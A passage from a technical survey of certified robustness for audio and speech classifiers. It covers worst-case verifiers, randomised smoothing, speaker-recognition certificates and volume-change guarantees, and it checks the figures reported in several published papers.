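More labels also make a proof harder, because it has to rule out every wrong one. As a rough illustration, if each wrong label had an independent 2% chance of defeating the proof, the proof would succeed 83% of the time with nine wrong labels and 50% of the time with 34. Real failures aren't independent, since most wrong words score far below the right one, but a list of 35 words is more likely than a list of ten to include easily confused words, such as "three" and "tree" in Speech Commands.

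The results for digits and commands cannot separate these causes, because the two networks differ in width and number of labels, and the recordings differ in length and background noise. Speech Commands also has more quiet frames, which cause problems in the logarithm, before the recurrent network begins.

### Noise too small to store

Both noise levels that Ryou and colleagues report for Speech Commands are below −90.3 dB, so if the box surrounds the stored samples, the original is the only 16-bit file in it. In that case, the proof is useful only against an attacker who can change the samples after they have been converted to floating-point numbers.

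The digit results cover more, because the box contains other 16-bit files if the recording's peak is at least 10,000 at −80 dB, or at least 3,163 at −70 dB. Many clearly recorded words reach these peaks, though a quiet speaker's may not.

This argument changes if the program resamples the recording before the verifier draws the box. Speech Commands recordings have 16,000 samples per second, and some systems halve this to 8 kHz to save computation. Resampling first applies a filter that removes frequencies above 4 kHz, then keeps every second sample. If an attacker moves the samples of the 16 kHz file alternately up and down by one step, this adds a tone at 8 kHz, which the filter removes almost entirely. The altered file differs from the original in every sample, but after resampling it lies inside a very small box.

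Some changes below 4 kHz also fit. With an ideal filter, a one-step change to a sample midway between two kept positions changes the value at each of those positions by about 0.32 steps, just inside the bound of 0.33 for a full-scale recording at −100 dB. A box drawn after resampling can therefore contain many storable 16 kHz files, although most of them differ from the original in ways that barely affect the network's input. Whether a certificate at −100 dB covers any file besides the original depends on where in the program the box is drawn.

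### Rounding errors of similar size

Noise this small is still much larger than the rounding error from storing samples as 32-bit floating-point numbers. If samples run from −1 to 1 and the recording reaches full scale, a bound of −100 dB limits the noise amplitude to 0.00001. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the bound is about 170 times the spacing.

Rounding in the preprocessing sums is a greater concern. Each real or imaginary part in the Fourier transform is a sum over, for example, 400 samples, and the program may round after every multiplication and addition. In the worst case, the error reaches about 0.000024 of the sum of the terms' absolute values, which is about 400 times the relative error of a single operation. For a frame whose samples average a tenth of the recording's peak in magnitude, this error is about a quarter of the largest change that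 noise at −100 dB can cause in the same sum. The fraction is about three quarters at −110 dB and about 2% at −80 dB.

Actual rounding errors mostly cancel and are usually much smaller than this limit. Murray's tests of image classifiers found no false certificates on ordinarily trained networks. But a strict proof has to cover the worst case, and at −110 dB the worst rounding error is nearly as large as the effect of the noise. A verifier can account for these errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by adding an allowance for rounding in the program that runs the classifier. Running both the verifier and the classifier in 64-bit arithmetic makes the errors negligible at these levels.

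Bukhari, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) point out in *Towards Verification-Aware Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* that speech recognition on a device such as a phone often uses scaled-down, quantized models, which store numbers with fewer digits and are more sensitive to disturbances. If a network stores its internal values in 8 bits, rounding can move each value by about 0.2% of its range. That is 54 dB below the range, which is far larger than the certified noise. A proof about the original network does not apply to the quantized version, which needs its own proof.

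### The distance to known attacks

The certified levels are far below those of published attacks. The table compares them with the mean level of Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech (−31 dB) and the quietest average level of Vadillo and Santana's universal noise (−48 dB). Each cell gives the gap in decibels and the corresponding amplitude ratio.

| PROVER result | Gap to −31 dB | Gap to −48 dB |
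|---|---|---|
| Digits, 70% certified at −80 dB | 49 dB, 280 times | 32 dB, 40 times |
| Commands, 46% certified at −100 dB | 69 dB, 2,800 times | 52 dB, 400 times |
| Commands, 75% certified at −110 dB | 79 dB, 8,900 times | 62 dB, 1,300 times |

The second column is the fairer comparison for Speech Commands, because Vadillo and Santana also attacked a keyword-spotting network trained on that dataset. Carlini and Wagner made a transcription system output a whole sentence they had chosen, which is harder and usually requires louder noise.

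Even the second column probably overstates the gap, because noise made for one recording can be quieter than universal noise. The attacked networks also differ from the certified ones. To measure the gap properly, someone would have to attack PROVER's own networks on the same 100 recordings and note the quietest noise that succeeds on each. This would also show how many of the undecided recordings are vulnerable.

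A 52 dB gap still limits the usefulness of the Speech Commands certificates. They rule out failures from tiny numerical disturbances, but an attacker's noise at −48 dB would be far outside the certified region.

### Proofs about speaker recognition

Some verifiers handle more time steps by working with simpler networks and starting from features instead of the waveform. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) does this for speaker recognition with RnnVerify, a tool for plain recurrent networks built from ReLUs.

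The obvious way to verify such a network is to make a copy of it for every time step, but the copies soon become too many for an exact solver. RnnVerify keeps one copy and replaces its memory with an ordinary input *m*, about which it assumes only that

*a·(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ b·(t − 1)*

at step *t*. This statement is an invariant, meaning that it holds at every step. RnnVerify proves it by induction. The memory starts at zero, so the statement is true at step 1. A verifier for non-recurrent networks then checks that if it is true at one step, it is also true at the next. Once the invariant holds, the same verifier checks the desired property on the single copy.

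In Jacoby and colleagues' running example, the inputs are at most 3, and the memory *m* can grow by at most 3 per step. The invariant *m ≤ 3(t − 1)* is enough to prove that the output cannot reach 16 within five steps.

The slopes *a* and *b* must give bounds loose enough for the induction to succeed and tight enough to prove the property. With one memory unit, RnnVerify finds them by binary search. With several units in a layer, loosening the bound on one unit can invalidate the bound on another, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to search for slopes that work for all of them.

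Jacoby and colleagues trained six small networks, of about 220 units each, to tell 20 speakers apart. Each network takes 40 numbers as input at every step, and the perturbation region allows each number to change by up to 0.01. They tested all six networks on 25 inputs at every sequence length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 cases. RnnVerify proved robustness in 1,919 cases (67%) and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was about an hour and a half. On a smaller network, RnnVerify handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that copies the network for each step had not finished after 24 hours.

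Unlike PROVER's, these proofs use 25 random points that stay constant over time, not recordings of speech, and a change of 0.01 in them has no equivalent in decibels. Each proof also compares the network's first choice only with the speaker it ranks second on the unaltered input. A certificate would have to rule out all 19 other speakers, because noise could lift the third choice above both.

Longer sequences again made proofs harder. The invariant's bounds keep widening at a constant rate, while the actual values in the network usually stabilize. Bounds that level off would fit those values better, and Jacoby and colleagues name more expressive invariants as the next step.

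### Star sets

In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) work with LSTMs but also start from features. They represent the possible values at each layer as a star set. Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and a list of directions, but it allows any linear constraints on how far a point can move in each direction.

Their first network distinguishes synthetic white, pink and brown noise from two features, the centre and the slope of the frequency spectrum over time. The second task uses recordings of nine men pronouncing two Japanese vowels, described by 12 coefficients per frame. The paper calls the nine classes vowels, but they must be the speakers, since there are nine men and only two vowels. The networks are 93.5% accurate with an LSTM alone and 96.5% with a convolutional layer in front.

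Pal and Johnson changed the features by 50% to 90% of their mean value. They report robustness to changes in every feature of every frame for 80% of the synthetic noises at the 50% setting and 8% at the 90% setting. For the vowel recordings and the plain LSTM, the figures are 75% and 8%. When they changed only one frame, the same LSTM kept its answer for every recording.

These networks withstand such large changes because the classes lie far apart. The three synthetic noises differ mainly in the slope of their spectrum, which is one of the two features. The result does not mean that the networks tolerate loud noise in a recording.

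The method is also unsound for LSTMs, which multiply changing quantities, because the paper's rule for multiplying two star sets leaves out part of the result. For example, two quantities that each lie between 1 and 3 both have a centre of 2 and can move by 1. Their product can be anything from 1 to 9, but the rule puts the centre at 4 and keeps the original directions, which reach from 2 to 6 at most. A verifier that follows this rule can therefore miss outputs that the network produces.

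For the vowel LSTM at the 50% setting, 68% of recordings are reported robust when one feature changes in every frame, but 75% when all 12 features do. Changing all 12 includes the case of changing only one, so the second figure cannot be higher at the same noise size. Unless the published code multiplies the sets differently, these percentages are better read as estimates than as certified fractions.

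### Waveform networks and general-purpose verifiers

A network that takes the raw waveform as input needs no preprocessing bounds, because the perturbation region is already a box around that input. Bukhari and colleagues at Maynooth University tried both waveform networks and networks that take a mel spectrogram as an image. They used the ten digits from Speech Commands, downsampled from 16 to 8 kHz for the waveform networks, and tested 1,000 recordings, 100 per digit, with a time limit of 60 seconds.

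The work used three general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, rather than one written for audio. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT performed better than Marabou. Each proof has to rule out the nine other digits, which is the same definition of a certificate used for PROVER.

In the example that Bukhari and colleagues print, one input can vary by ±0.05 around 0.13725, from 0.08725 to 0.18725. The centre equals 35/255, a pixel value in an image with 256 shades of grey, so the example almost certainly belongs to a spectrogram network, where a change of 0.05 is about 13 shades of grey. On a waveform scaled to a peak of 1, the same change would be noise at −26 dB, which is louder than the average attack on DeepSpeech.

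Bukhari and colleagues met mostly practical obstacles. The verifiers had limited support for one-dimensional convolutions, the natural building block for a waveform network, and accepted only square filters, so they had to adapt their networks. They also found robustness hard to formalize when preprocessing was complex. They propose designing speech networks with verification in mind from the start.

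Training is part of such a design. Bukhari and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns from recordings altered by an attack during training. This makes attacks harder but does not necessarily make proofs easier, as De Palma notes for networks in general. Certified training is meant to make proofs easier. At each step, the program computes the verifier's lower bound on the margin between the true label and the others, and adjusts the weights to raise it. For a PROVER-type network, this would favour gates that operate where their surfaces are nearly flat and the bounding planes fit closely. Certified training usually reduces accuracy on clean recordings, and computing the bounds at every training step would be slow for an LSTM whose proofs take many seconds each.

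## Certifying by adding random noise

The worst-case proofs described so far need bounding lines or planes for every curved operation in the preprocessing and the network, but randomised smoothing does not. It takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a recording and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard form of this guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The guarantee carries over to audio because a recording, like an image, is a list of numbers.

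### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let *f* be any classifier. Add to every sample of the recording an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and call this list of random numbers *η*. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* is most likely to give to the noisy copy:

*g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).*

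Suppose that *f* gives the label *A* to noisy copies of *x* with probability at least *p*, and that *p* is above one half. Then *g* returns *A* for every altered recording *x + δ* whose noise *δ* has a Euclidean length below

*R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).*

*Φ⁻¹(p)* is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. It is 1.28 for *p* = 0.9, 2.33 for *p* = 0.99 and 3.09 for *p* = 0.999. The certified radius therefore grows with the noise level and the size of the majority.

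The proof asks how far the majority could shrink when an attacker moves the recording by *δ*. Moving the recording moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Some points become more likely to be drawn and others less likely, and how much this changes for a given point depends only on its position along the direction of *δ*. The worst possible *f* gives the label *A* to exactly those points that lose the most probability, which are the ones furthest back in that direction. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to *δ*, at a distance of *σ·Φ⁻¹(p)* in front of *x*. After the move, the share of copies with the label *A* is

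*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),*

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. This stays above one half as long as *‖δ‖* is below *σ·Φ⁻¹(p)*. Any other *f* with the same initial majority loses less.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without more information about *f*, because for any noise with Euclidean norm above *R*, some classifier with the same vote changes its answer. If the probability of the runner-up label is also known to be at most *q*, the radius is *(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))*, which reduces to the simpler formula when *q = 1 − p*.

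This argument does not depend on what happens inside *f*, so *f* can contain LSTMs, attention, a logarithm of nearly empty frequency bands or rounding in 8-bit arithmetic, all of which are difficult for a verifier that tracks bounds. The preprocessing needs no separate treatment because it is part of *f*.

### Estimating the majority

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling:

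1. Run *f* on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run *f* on *n* fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on *p* that holds with probability 1 − α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

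The second step needs fresh copies because recounting the first step's votes would overstate the support for a label that won partly by luck.

The confidence bound costs some radius. If the candidate wins 9,900 of 10,000 votes and α is 0.001, the bound on *p* is about 0.987 rather than 0.99, and the radius is about 2.21σ rather than 2.33σ. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that *p* is 1. The bound is then *α^(1/n)*, which puts a ceiling on the radius:

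*R_max = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).*

For α = 0.001, the radius can be at most about 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in copies raises this limit by less, so the practical way to get a larger radius is to use a larger σ.

### The costs

Certifying one recording requires running the classifier thousands of times. In tests by Cohen and colleagues that used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying a small image took 15 seconds and a full-sized photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor.

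The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier *g*, so a product has to run *g* rather than *f* to keep it. Each prediction from *g* also takes more than one pass, but it needs fewer noisy copies than certification because it only has to identify the most common class. With 100 copies, a prediction for a photograph took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

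An attacker can exploit these abstentions. Noise just inside the certified radius may shrink the majority until the vote is nearly tied, and a program that uses a limited number of noisy copies will then often abstain. An attacker who cannot turn "stop" into "go" may therefore still make a voice assistant ignore "stop".

*f* has to recognise noisy recordings, so its training usually includes random noise. If σ is too large, the noise drowns out the speech. The added noise is far larger than the noise the method certifies against. For a recording of *T* samples, a random *η* has a length of about *σ√T*, while the certified radius is at most a few σ. For a one-second clip at 16 kHz and the maximum radius of 3.20σ, the added noise is about 40 times as large as the certified noise, or 32 dB louder.

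### Smoothing on spoken commands and environmental sounds

Park and colleagues tested smoothing on Speech Commands, which has 12 classes, and on ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds with 50 classes. Their classifier is a small convolutional network that computes 64 log-mel features per frame, and they trained it with random noise of standard deviation 0.005. The table shows the share of all test clips that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius above zero, together with the median radius and its equivalent SNR.

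| σ | Median radius | Commands: certified | Commands: median SNR | Sounds: certified | Sounds: median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

A lower SNR means the certificate covers louder noise. A clip counts as certified here even if its radius is tiny, so the median columns give a better idea of the noise covered.

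These results are for noise added to the waveform. Adding the noise to the log-mel features instead certified 91.59% of spoken commands at σ = 0.02, slightly fewer than the 92.10% for the waveform. For environmental sounds, adding noise to the features certified more than adding it to the waveform. In both cases, though, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one guarantee covers changes to the waveform and the other covers changes to the features.

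Park and colleagues also examined what happens when a program processes the waveform further after the noise is added, for example by cutting off samples outside the range −1 to 1. The theorem still holds for the same ball around the recording, but it applies to the combination of this step and the network. The certificate therefore applies to the deployed program only if that program includes the same step.

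For σ = 0.0025, they measured how much the later step changes the effective noise, meaning the difference between what the network receives and the clean recording, divided by the noise originally added:

| Step after adding noise | Commands: ratio | Sounds: ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Restoring the RMS value | 0.999985 | 0.999996 |
| Clipping at ±1 | 271.65 | 230.64 |
| Restoring the peak | 351.03 | 350.61 |

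Clipping also lowered the certified share from 92.25% to 80.05% for commands and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. Park and colleagues conclude that the radius alone is not enough and that a report should also state where the noise was added, how the volume was set, the SNR and any later processing.

### Checking the published figures

Some simple arithmetic, which the paper does not include, changes how these tables should be read.

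With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.1986σ. For the four noise levels, this limit is 0.007996, 0.015993, 0.031986 and 0.063972, which exactly matches the published medians. At least half of the clips behind each median therefore produced a unanimous vote. The medians reflect the number of copies and the chosen σ, and any classifier with enough unanimous votes would have the same ones. The share of certified commands barely changes as σ increases eightfold, so even the loudest noise tested is well below the level at which this classifier starts to fail.

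The SNR figures imply that every clip has an RMS value of 1. A one-second clip then has an ℓ2 norm of √16,000, or about 126.5, so a radius of 0.007996 corresponds to 83.98 dB. For a five-second clip, the same radius corresponds to 90.97 dB. Both values match the table, so the 7 dB gap is due entirely to the clips' duration.

An RMS value of 1 also explains the clipping results. A recording with this RMS value must have samples outside the range −1 to 1, unless every sample is exactly 1 or −1, so clipping cuts the clean signal as well as the noise. Noise with σ = 0.0025 is 0.0025 times the size of the recording, so an effective noise 271.65 times larger is 0.68 times the recording's size. Nearly all of that is speech that the clipping removed. Clipping would change very little in a program that already keeps its samples between −1 and 1, so neither the ratio nor the drop in certified clips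 is a good guide to the effect of clipping in ordinary use.

The result for the peak does not fit the formula printed in the paper, which multiplies the noisy recording by the clean peak divided by the noisy peak. Noise this faint hardly changes the peak, so that factor is almost 1 and the ratio should also be close to 1, not 351. The code probably scaled every noisy clip to a peak of 1 instead, which would fit the published figure. That scaling would remove 351.03 × 0.0025 = 0.878 of the recording, so the typical peak would have been about 8.2 beforehand.

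The general warning about later processing survives these corrections, but the ratios in the hundreds come mainly from an unusual choice of scale.

### Comparison with worst-case bounds

If this reading of the peak result is right, it also supplies the crest factor needed to convert a smoothing certificate to a relative level. A peak of 8.2 and an RMS value of 1 give a crest factor of about 18 dB. A ball contains a box at *D* = −SNR − crest factor, so the median certificate at σ = 0.02 covers a box at

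*D* = −65.9 − 18.2 ≈ −84 dB.

The figure varies with a clip's crest factor. A crest factor of 12 dB would give −78 dB, and one of 24 dB would give −90 dB. For a 16-bit recording that peaks at full scale, −84 dB allows changes of two quantisation steps, so the box contains 16-bit files other than the original.

The nearest worst-case result on Speech Commands is the one that Lin and colleagues obtained at −85 dB with the single-plane version of PROVER.

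| | Smoothing | PROVER, single plane |
|---|---|---|
| Relative level | about −84 dB (converted) | −85 dB |
| Certified share of all clips | at least about 46% | about 5% |
| Network | convolutional, trained with noise | two-layer LSTM |
| Labels | 12 | 35 |
| Guarantee | 99.9% confidence per clip | deterministic |

The 46% is half of the 92.10%, assuming the median was taken over the certified clips. The 5% is the published 6% of correctly classified clips multiplied by the network's 80% accuracy, assuming Lin and colleagues used the same network as Ryou and colleagues.

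Smoothing does far better even though the conversion leaves out the louder noises in the ball, such as a single-sample click at about −42 dB. The published smoothing results are also limited by σ and the number of copies, while PROVER's results are already close to zero at this level.

However, the table compares whole systems, not just methods of proof. The convolutional network has fewer labels to distinguish, is more accurate before certification and was trained with random noise, so it may be more robust whichever method is used. A more direct test would train PROVER's LSTM with and without noise, then certify the same 100 recordings with both methods. This would be easy because smoothing only requires the ability to run the network.

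PROVER certifies the unmodified network, which then needs only one run per recording. A smoothed classifier has to run its network on many noisy copies of every word and take a vote, which is a serious burden for a battery-powered keyword spotter that listens continuously.

### Removing the noise before classifying

A larger σ would extend the radius if the classifier could still recognize the speech. One approach is to remove most of the random noise before the recording reaches the classifier. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called AudioPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates sound by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Such a model is also a good denoiser. For certification, AudioPure denoises each noisy copy in a single step and passes the result to an existing classifier,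 which needs no retraining. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as *f*.

Wu and colleagues tested this on the ten digits from Speech Commands with 100,000 copies per recording. The table gives the percentage of recordings that were both classified correctly and certified at each radius, for σ = 0.5.

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
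|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 30 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier trained with noise | 49 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| AudioPure | 45 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 |

Denoising helps most at large radii. At radius 0.25, AudioPure is only one point ahead of a classifier trained with noise, and at radius 0 it is behind. With σ = 1, it leads at every radius, but its share falls to 27% at radius 0 and 8% at radius 1.5. Figures near 10% mean little, because a program that always answered "seven" would be right about a tenth of the time, however much noise was added.

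These radii are much larger than those in Park and colleagues' tests on Speech Commands, even allowing for different scales. If full scale is 1, as is usual in such software, a radius of 0.25 covers all noise with an amplitude up to about 0.002 in a one-second clip. That is −54 dB relative to a recording at full scale, and a higher level relative to a quieter one. AudioPure certifies 40% of the digits at this radius, and the noise level is within a few decibels of the quietest universal noise that Vadillo and Santana used to fool a keyword spotter.

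Smoothing at σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy on the test digits from 100% to less than half, even without an attack. If the speech has an RMS value of 0.1, the random noise at this setting is five times as large and carries 25 times the energy. Park and colleagues' loudest noise was only 0.02 times the size of the speech. Neither experiment covers the range of about 48 dB between these noise levels, which most likely contains a useful compromise between accuracy and radius.

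AudioPure's results against actual attacks look much better, but they concern a different set-up and are not certified. With a little noise and a few denoising steps, it correctly classified 97% of clean recordings and 84% after a 100-step attack that was designed with full knowledge of the defence and could change each sample by up to 0.002. Under the same attack, adversarial training reached 71% and the undefended classifier 1%. A denoiser that worked on spectrograms instead of waveforms also reached 71%, but it fell to 49% when the attack limited total energy instead of peak amplitude, while the waveform version stayed at 84%.

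### Speaker recognition

A speaker-recognition system usually has no fixed list of labels, because new people can enrol after training. The network converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for recordings of the same voice. The system averages the embeddings of a person's enrolment recordings to get a centroid, and identifies the speaker of a new recording by finding the centroid nearest to its embedding.

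At the AAAI conference in 2025, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, presented a form of smoothing for such systems. It averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let *g(x)* be this average, *c₁* the nearest centroid and *c₂* the second nearest, with both centroids scaled to length 1. Define

*φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2·‖c₁ − c₂‖),*

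where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. This number is between 0 and 1, and it exceeds one half exactly when *g(x)* is closer to *c₁* than to *c₂*. The certified radius is

*R = σ·Φ⁻¹(φ).*

The formula works for the same reason as the one for votes. Adding *δ* to the recording changes *Φ⁻¹* of any smoothed quantity between 0 and 1 by at most *‖δ‖/σ*. An attacker therefore needs noise of length at least *R* to bring φ down to one half.

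Unlike a vote share, φ cannot approach 1 in practice. If two centroids are at right angles, φ is 0.85 and the radius is 1.05σ even when every noisy copy lands exactly on *c₁*, however many copies the program uses. Voting with 100,000 copies can certify a radius of up to 3.81σ. This helps explain why Korzh and colleagues found larger radii with ordinary smoothing on a fixed list of speakers. Their method is for cases without such a list.

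The published theorem has a gap when there are three or more speakers, because the second-nearest centroid is not always the easiest for an attacker to reach. Suppose three centroids lie on a circle at 0°, 20° and −32°, and *g(x)* points to −5°. The centroid at 0° is nearest and the one at 20° is second, 25° away compared with 27° for the third. But the halfway line between the first and third centroids is at −16°, only 11° from *g(x)*, while the line between the first and second is at 10°, 15° away. The published formula checks only the more distant line, so its radius can be too large. Computing φ against every other centroid and keeping the smallest value fixes the theorem with almost no extra computation. The correction is probably small when there are many speakers at similar distances from each other.

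The stated confidence needs a correction as well. The program estimates *g(x)* from random copies, computes a confidence interval for the distance to every centroid, and adds copies until the two nearest stand out clearly from the rest. If they still do not stand out at the maximum number of copies, it abstains. Each interval may fail with probability α, and Korzh and colleagues give the total failure probability for *K* speakers as

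*1 − (1 − α)^(K+1).*

At the default settings, α = 0.001 and *K* = 1,118, the failure probability is 67%, so the formal guarantee for a single recording holds with only 33% confidence. The real failure rate is surely much lower, because the intervals are conservative. But a 99.9% guarantee needs an α of about one in a million, which would take roughly twice as many copies for the same precision.

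The experiments used VoxCeleb, a large collection of speech by people of more than 140 nationalities, with three-second recordings, σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Each speaker enrolled with five recordings, and the test recordings came from 118 speakers. The ECAPA-TDNN network starts from a mel spectrogram, and a network from the Pyannote toolkit starts from the waveform. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified the speaker correctly in 95.0% of recordings and Pyannote in 88.3%. Smoothing raised the equal error rate, at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. Certifying one recording took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds with Pyannote.

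Korzh and colleagues report slightly higher certified accuracy than an earlier method for embeddings, in every setting they tried. Certification became harder with more enrolled speakers. More enrolment recordings and longer test recordings improved the results until they levelled off. The published curves for the default noise level cover radii of up to about 0.005. If the recordings have an RMS value of 0.1, a radius of 0.004 corresponds to an SNR of about 75 dB, which is in the same range as the results for spoken commands. In tests with actual attacks, the Pyannote network withstood noise much larger than the certified radii, with and without smoothing, although stronger attacks might succeed with less noise.

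The method covers speaker identification, where the system picks one person from a group, but not speaker verification, because the formula needs a second centroid and a claimed identity supplies only one. A certificate holds only for the recording that the program tested. If the same person speaks again, the new recording has its own radius, which may be zero. The certificates offer no protection against deepfakes, because a cloned voice is not a small addition to a genuine recording.

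### Spoken dialogue and voice anti-spoofing

Researchers have recently applied smoothing to larger audio systems, where the certificate covers something further removed from the sound itself. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, study assistants that listen and talk at the same time. These models compress incoming sound into a list of numbers, then round them to entries in a codebook. Shamsaie and Modarressi add random noise just before the rounding, with more noise in directions where ordinary speech varies more. The certificate therefore covers an ellipsoid of compressed values. It guarantees the broad meaning of the reply, as judged by a separate program, but not its exact words.

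With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed 0.616, and 47.0% of decisions were certified at a radius of 0.5. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that the largest radius corresponds to noise 26 dB below the masking threshold, the loudest level at which other sounds still hide it. The attacks they consider range from 20 dB below the threshold to the threshold itself, so the certificate covers none of them. The headline result, a fall in successful hijackings from 91.7% to 8.3%, comes from a version of the model that runs without smoothing and has no certificate.

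The theorem requires the shape of the noise to stay fixed, and one version of the certificate takes that shape from the clean recording. A deployed assistant receives only the altered recording and might derive a different shape from it, so it would run a different smoothed classifier from the certified one. Using one shape for all recordings, which the paper also allows, avoids this problem.

Korzh and colleagues' certificates cannot address synthetic or cloned speech. Voice anti-spoofing is the task of telling such speech from a real speaker's. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of guarantee for this task, an upper bound on the probability that the detector gets a random sample wrong. The samples are made by applying random changes to a recording, such as pitch shifts or added noise, or by drawing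 random outputs from a speech generator. If *Z* is the detector's score for the right answer, an error means that *Z* is below one half. For any negative *t*, *e^(t(Z − ½))* is greater than 1 when the detector makes an error and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of an error. The method estimates this average from several batches of samples, takes the largest batch average and adds a safety margin.

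The stated error probability applies when *t* is fixed in advance, but the published algorithm picks the best *t* after drawing the samples, so the result is somewhat optimistic. Choosing *t* on a separate set of samples would solve this. A simpler alternative would be to count the errors and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Such a bound helps estimate how often a detector will miss a particular generator's speech, and it applies even to changes that can't be described by a ball or box. But it is an average over random draws, while the smoothing theorem covers all noise within the radius, so an attacker who can try many synthetic voices can keep one that passes even if the detector catches 99.9% of them.

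## Certifying against volume changes

Smoothing and worst-case bounds both cover small additions to a recording. A volume change is a different kind of alteration because it multiplies every sample by the same factor. For a limit of *B* decibels, the perturbation region is

*S(x) = all recordings 10^(β/20)·x with −B ≤ β ≤ B.*

An attacker who adds noise to a one-second clip can choose 16,000 numbers, but one who changes the volume can choose only β. The change can still be large. At β = 6, every sample roughly doubles, so the difference between the new recording and the original is about as loud as the original, but a listener still hears the same word, only louder.

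The certificates described so far cover only tiny changes in volume. A box at a relative level of −80 dB lets the loudest sample change by one part in 10,000, so it covers gain changes of at most 0.0009 dB. Listeners typically begin to notice a change at around 1 dB.

### Adding random decibels

Researchers at ETH Zurich gave the first certificates for volume changes. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the fact that successive gains add up in decibels:

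*10^(r/20)·(10^(β/20)·x) = 10^((r+β)/20)·x.*

A program can therefore run the network on the recording at many random volumes, drawing each gain *r* from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and take a majority vote. An attacker's gain β shifts the centre of that distribution, so the smoothing theorem applies to the single number β. If the winning label has probability at least *p*, no volume change smaller than *σ·Φ⁻¹(p)* decibels can change the result.

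Smoothing over volume reduces the classifier's accuracy much less than smoothing over the waveform, because a word played 3 dB louder or quieter is just as easy to recognise.

*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) replaces the bell curve by drawing the factor itself from a Rayleigh distribution, which has only positive values and a longer tail on one side. The resulting guarantee is lopsided. With *p* = 0.9, it covers factors from 0.39 to 1.82, which for volume would mean 8.2 dB quieter to 5.2 dB louder. That could suit audio, where the file format limits large increases. Muravev and Petiushko mention volume as an example, but their experiments are on images, mainly with gamma correction, a brightness adjustment.

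### What rounding does to the proof

The addition rule is exact for real numbers but not for 16-bit files. Suppose a sample has the value 7 and an attacker lowers the volume by 6 dB. The result, 3.51, rounds to 4. If the program then draws a gain of +6 dB, it gets 7.98, which rounds to 8. Under the theorem, the two gains should cancel and return the sample to 7.

Fischer and colleagues treat the gap between the two results as additive noise and look for a bound *E* on its Euclidean length. They then use ordinary smoothing to replace the network with one certified against noise of length *E*. For every random volume, the program classifies several hundred copies with random noise added. The volume counts towards the majority only if the vote among these copies is clear enough to withstand the rounding error.

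They describe three versions of the method:

- BaseSPT ignores the error. It is a heuristic, and its computed radius can be wrong. For rotated photographs from CIFAR-10, an image dataset, Fischer and colleagues found violations for 14 of 30 images.
- DistSPT estimates *E* in advance from a collection of recordings. Its guarantee depends on new recordings resembling that collection.
- IndivSPT computes *E* for the recording it receives, by working out which originals could have produced that file within the allowed range of gains.

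### The Speech Commands experiment

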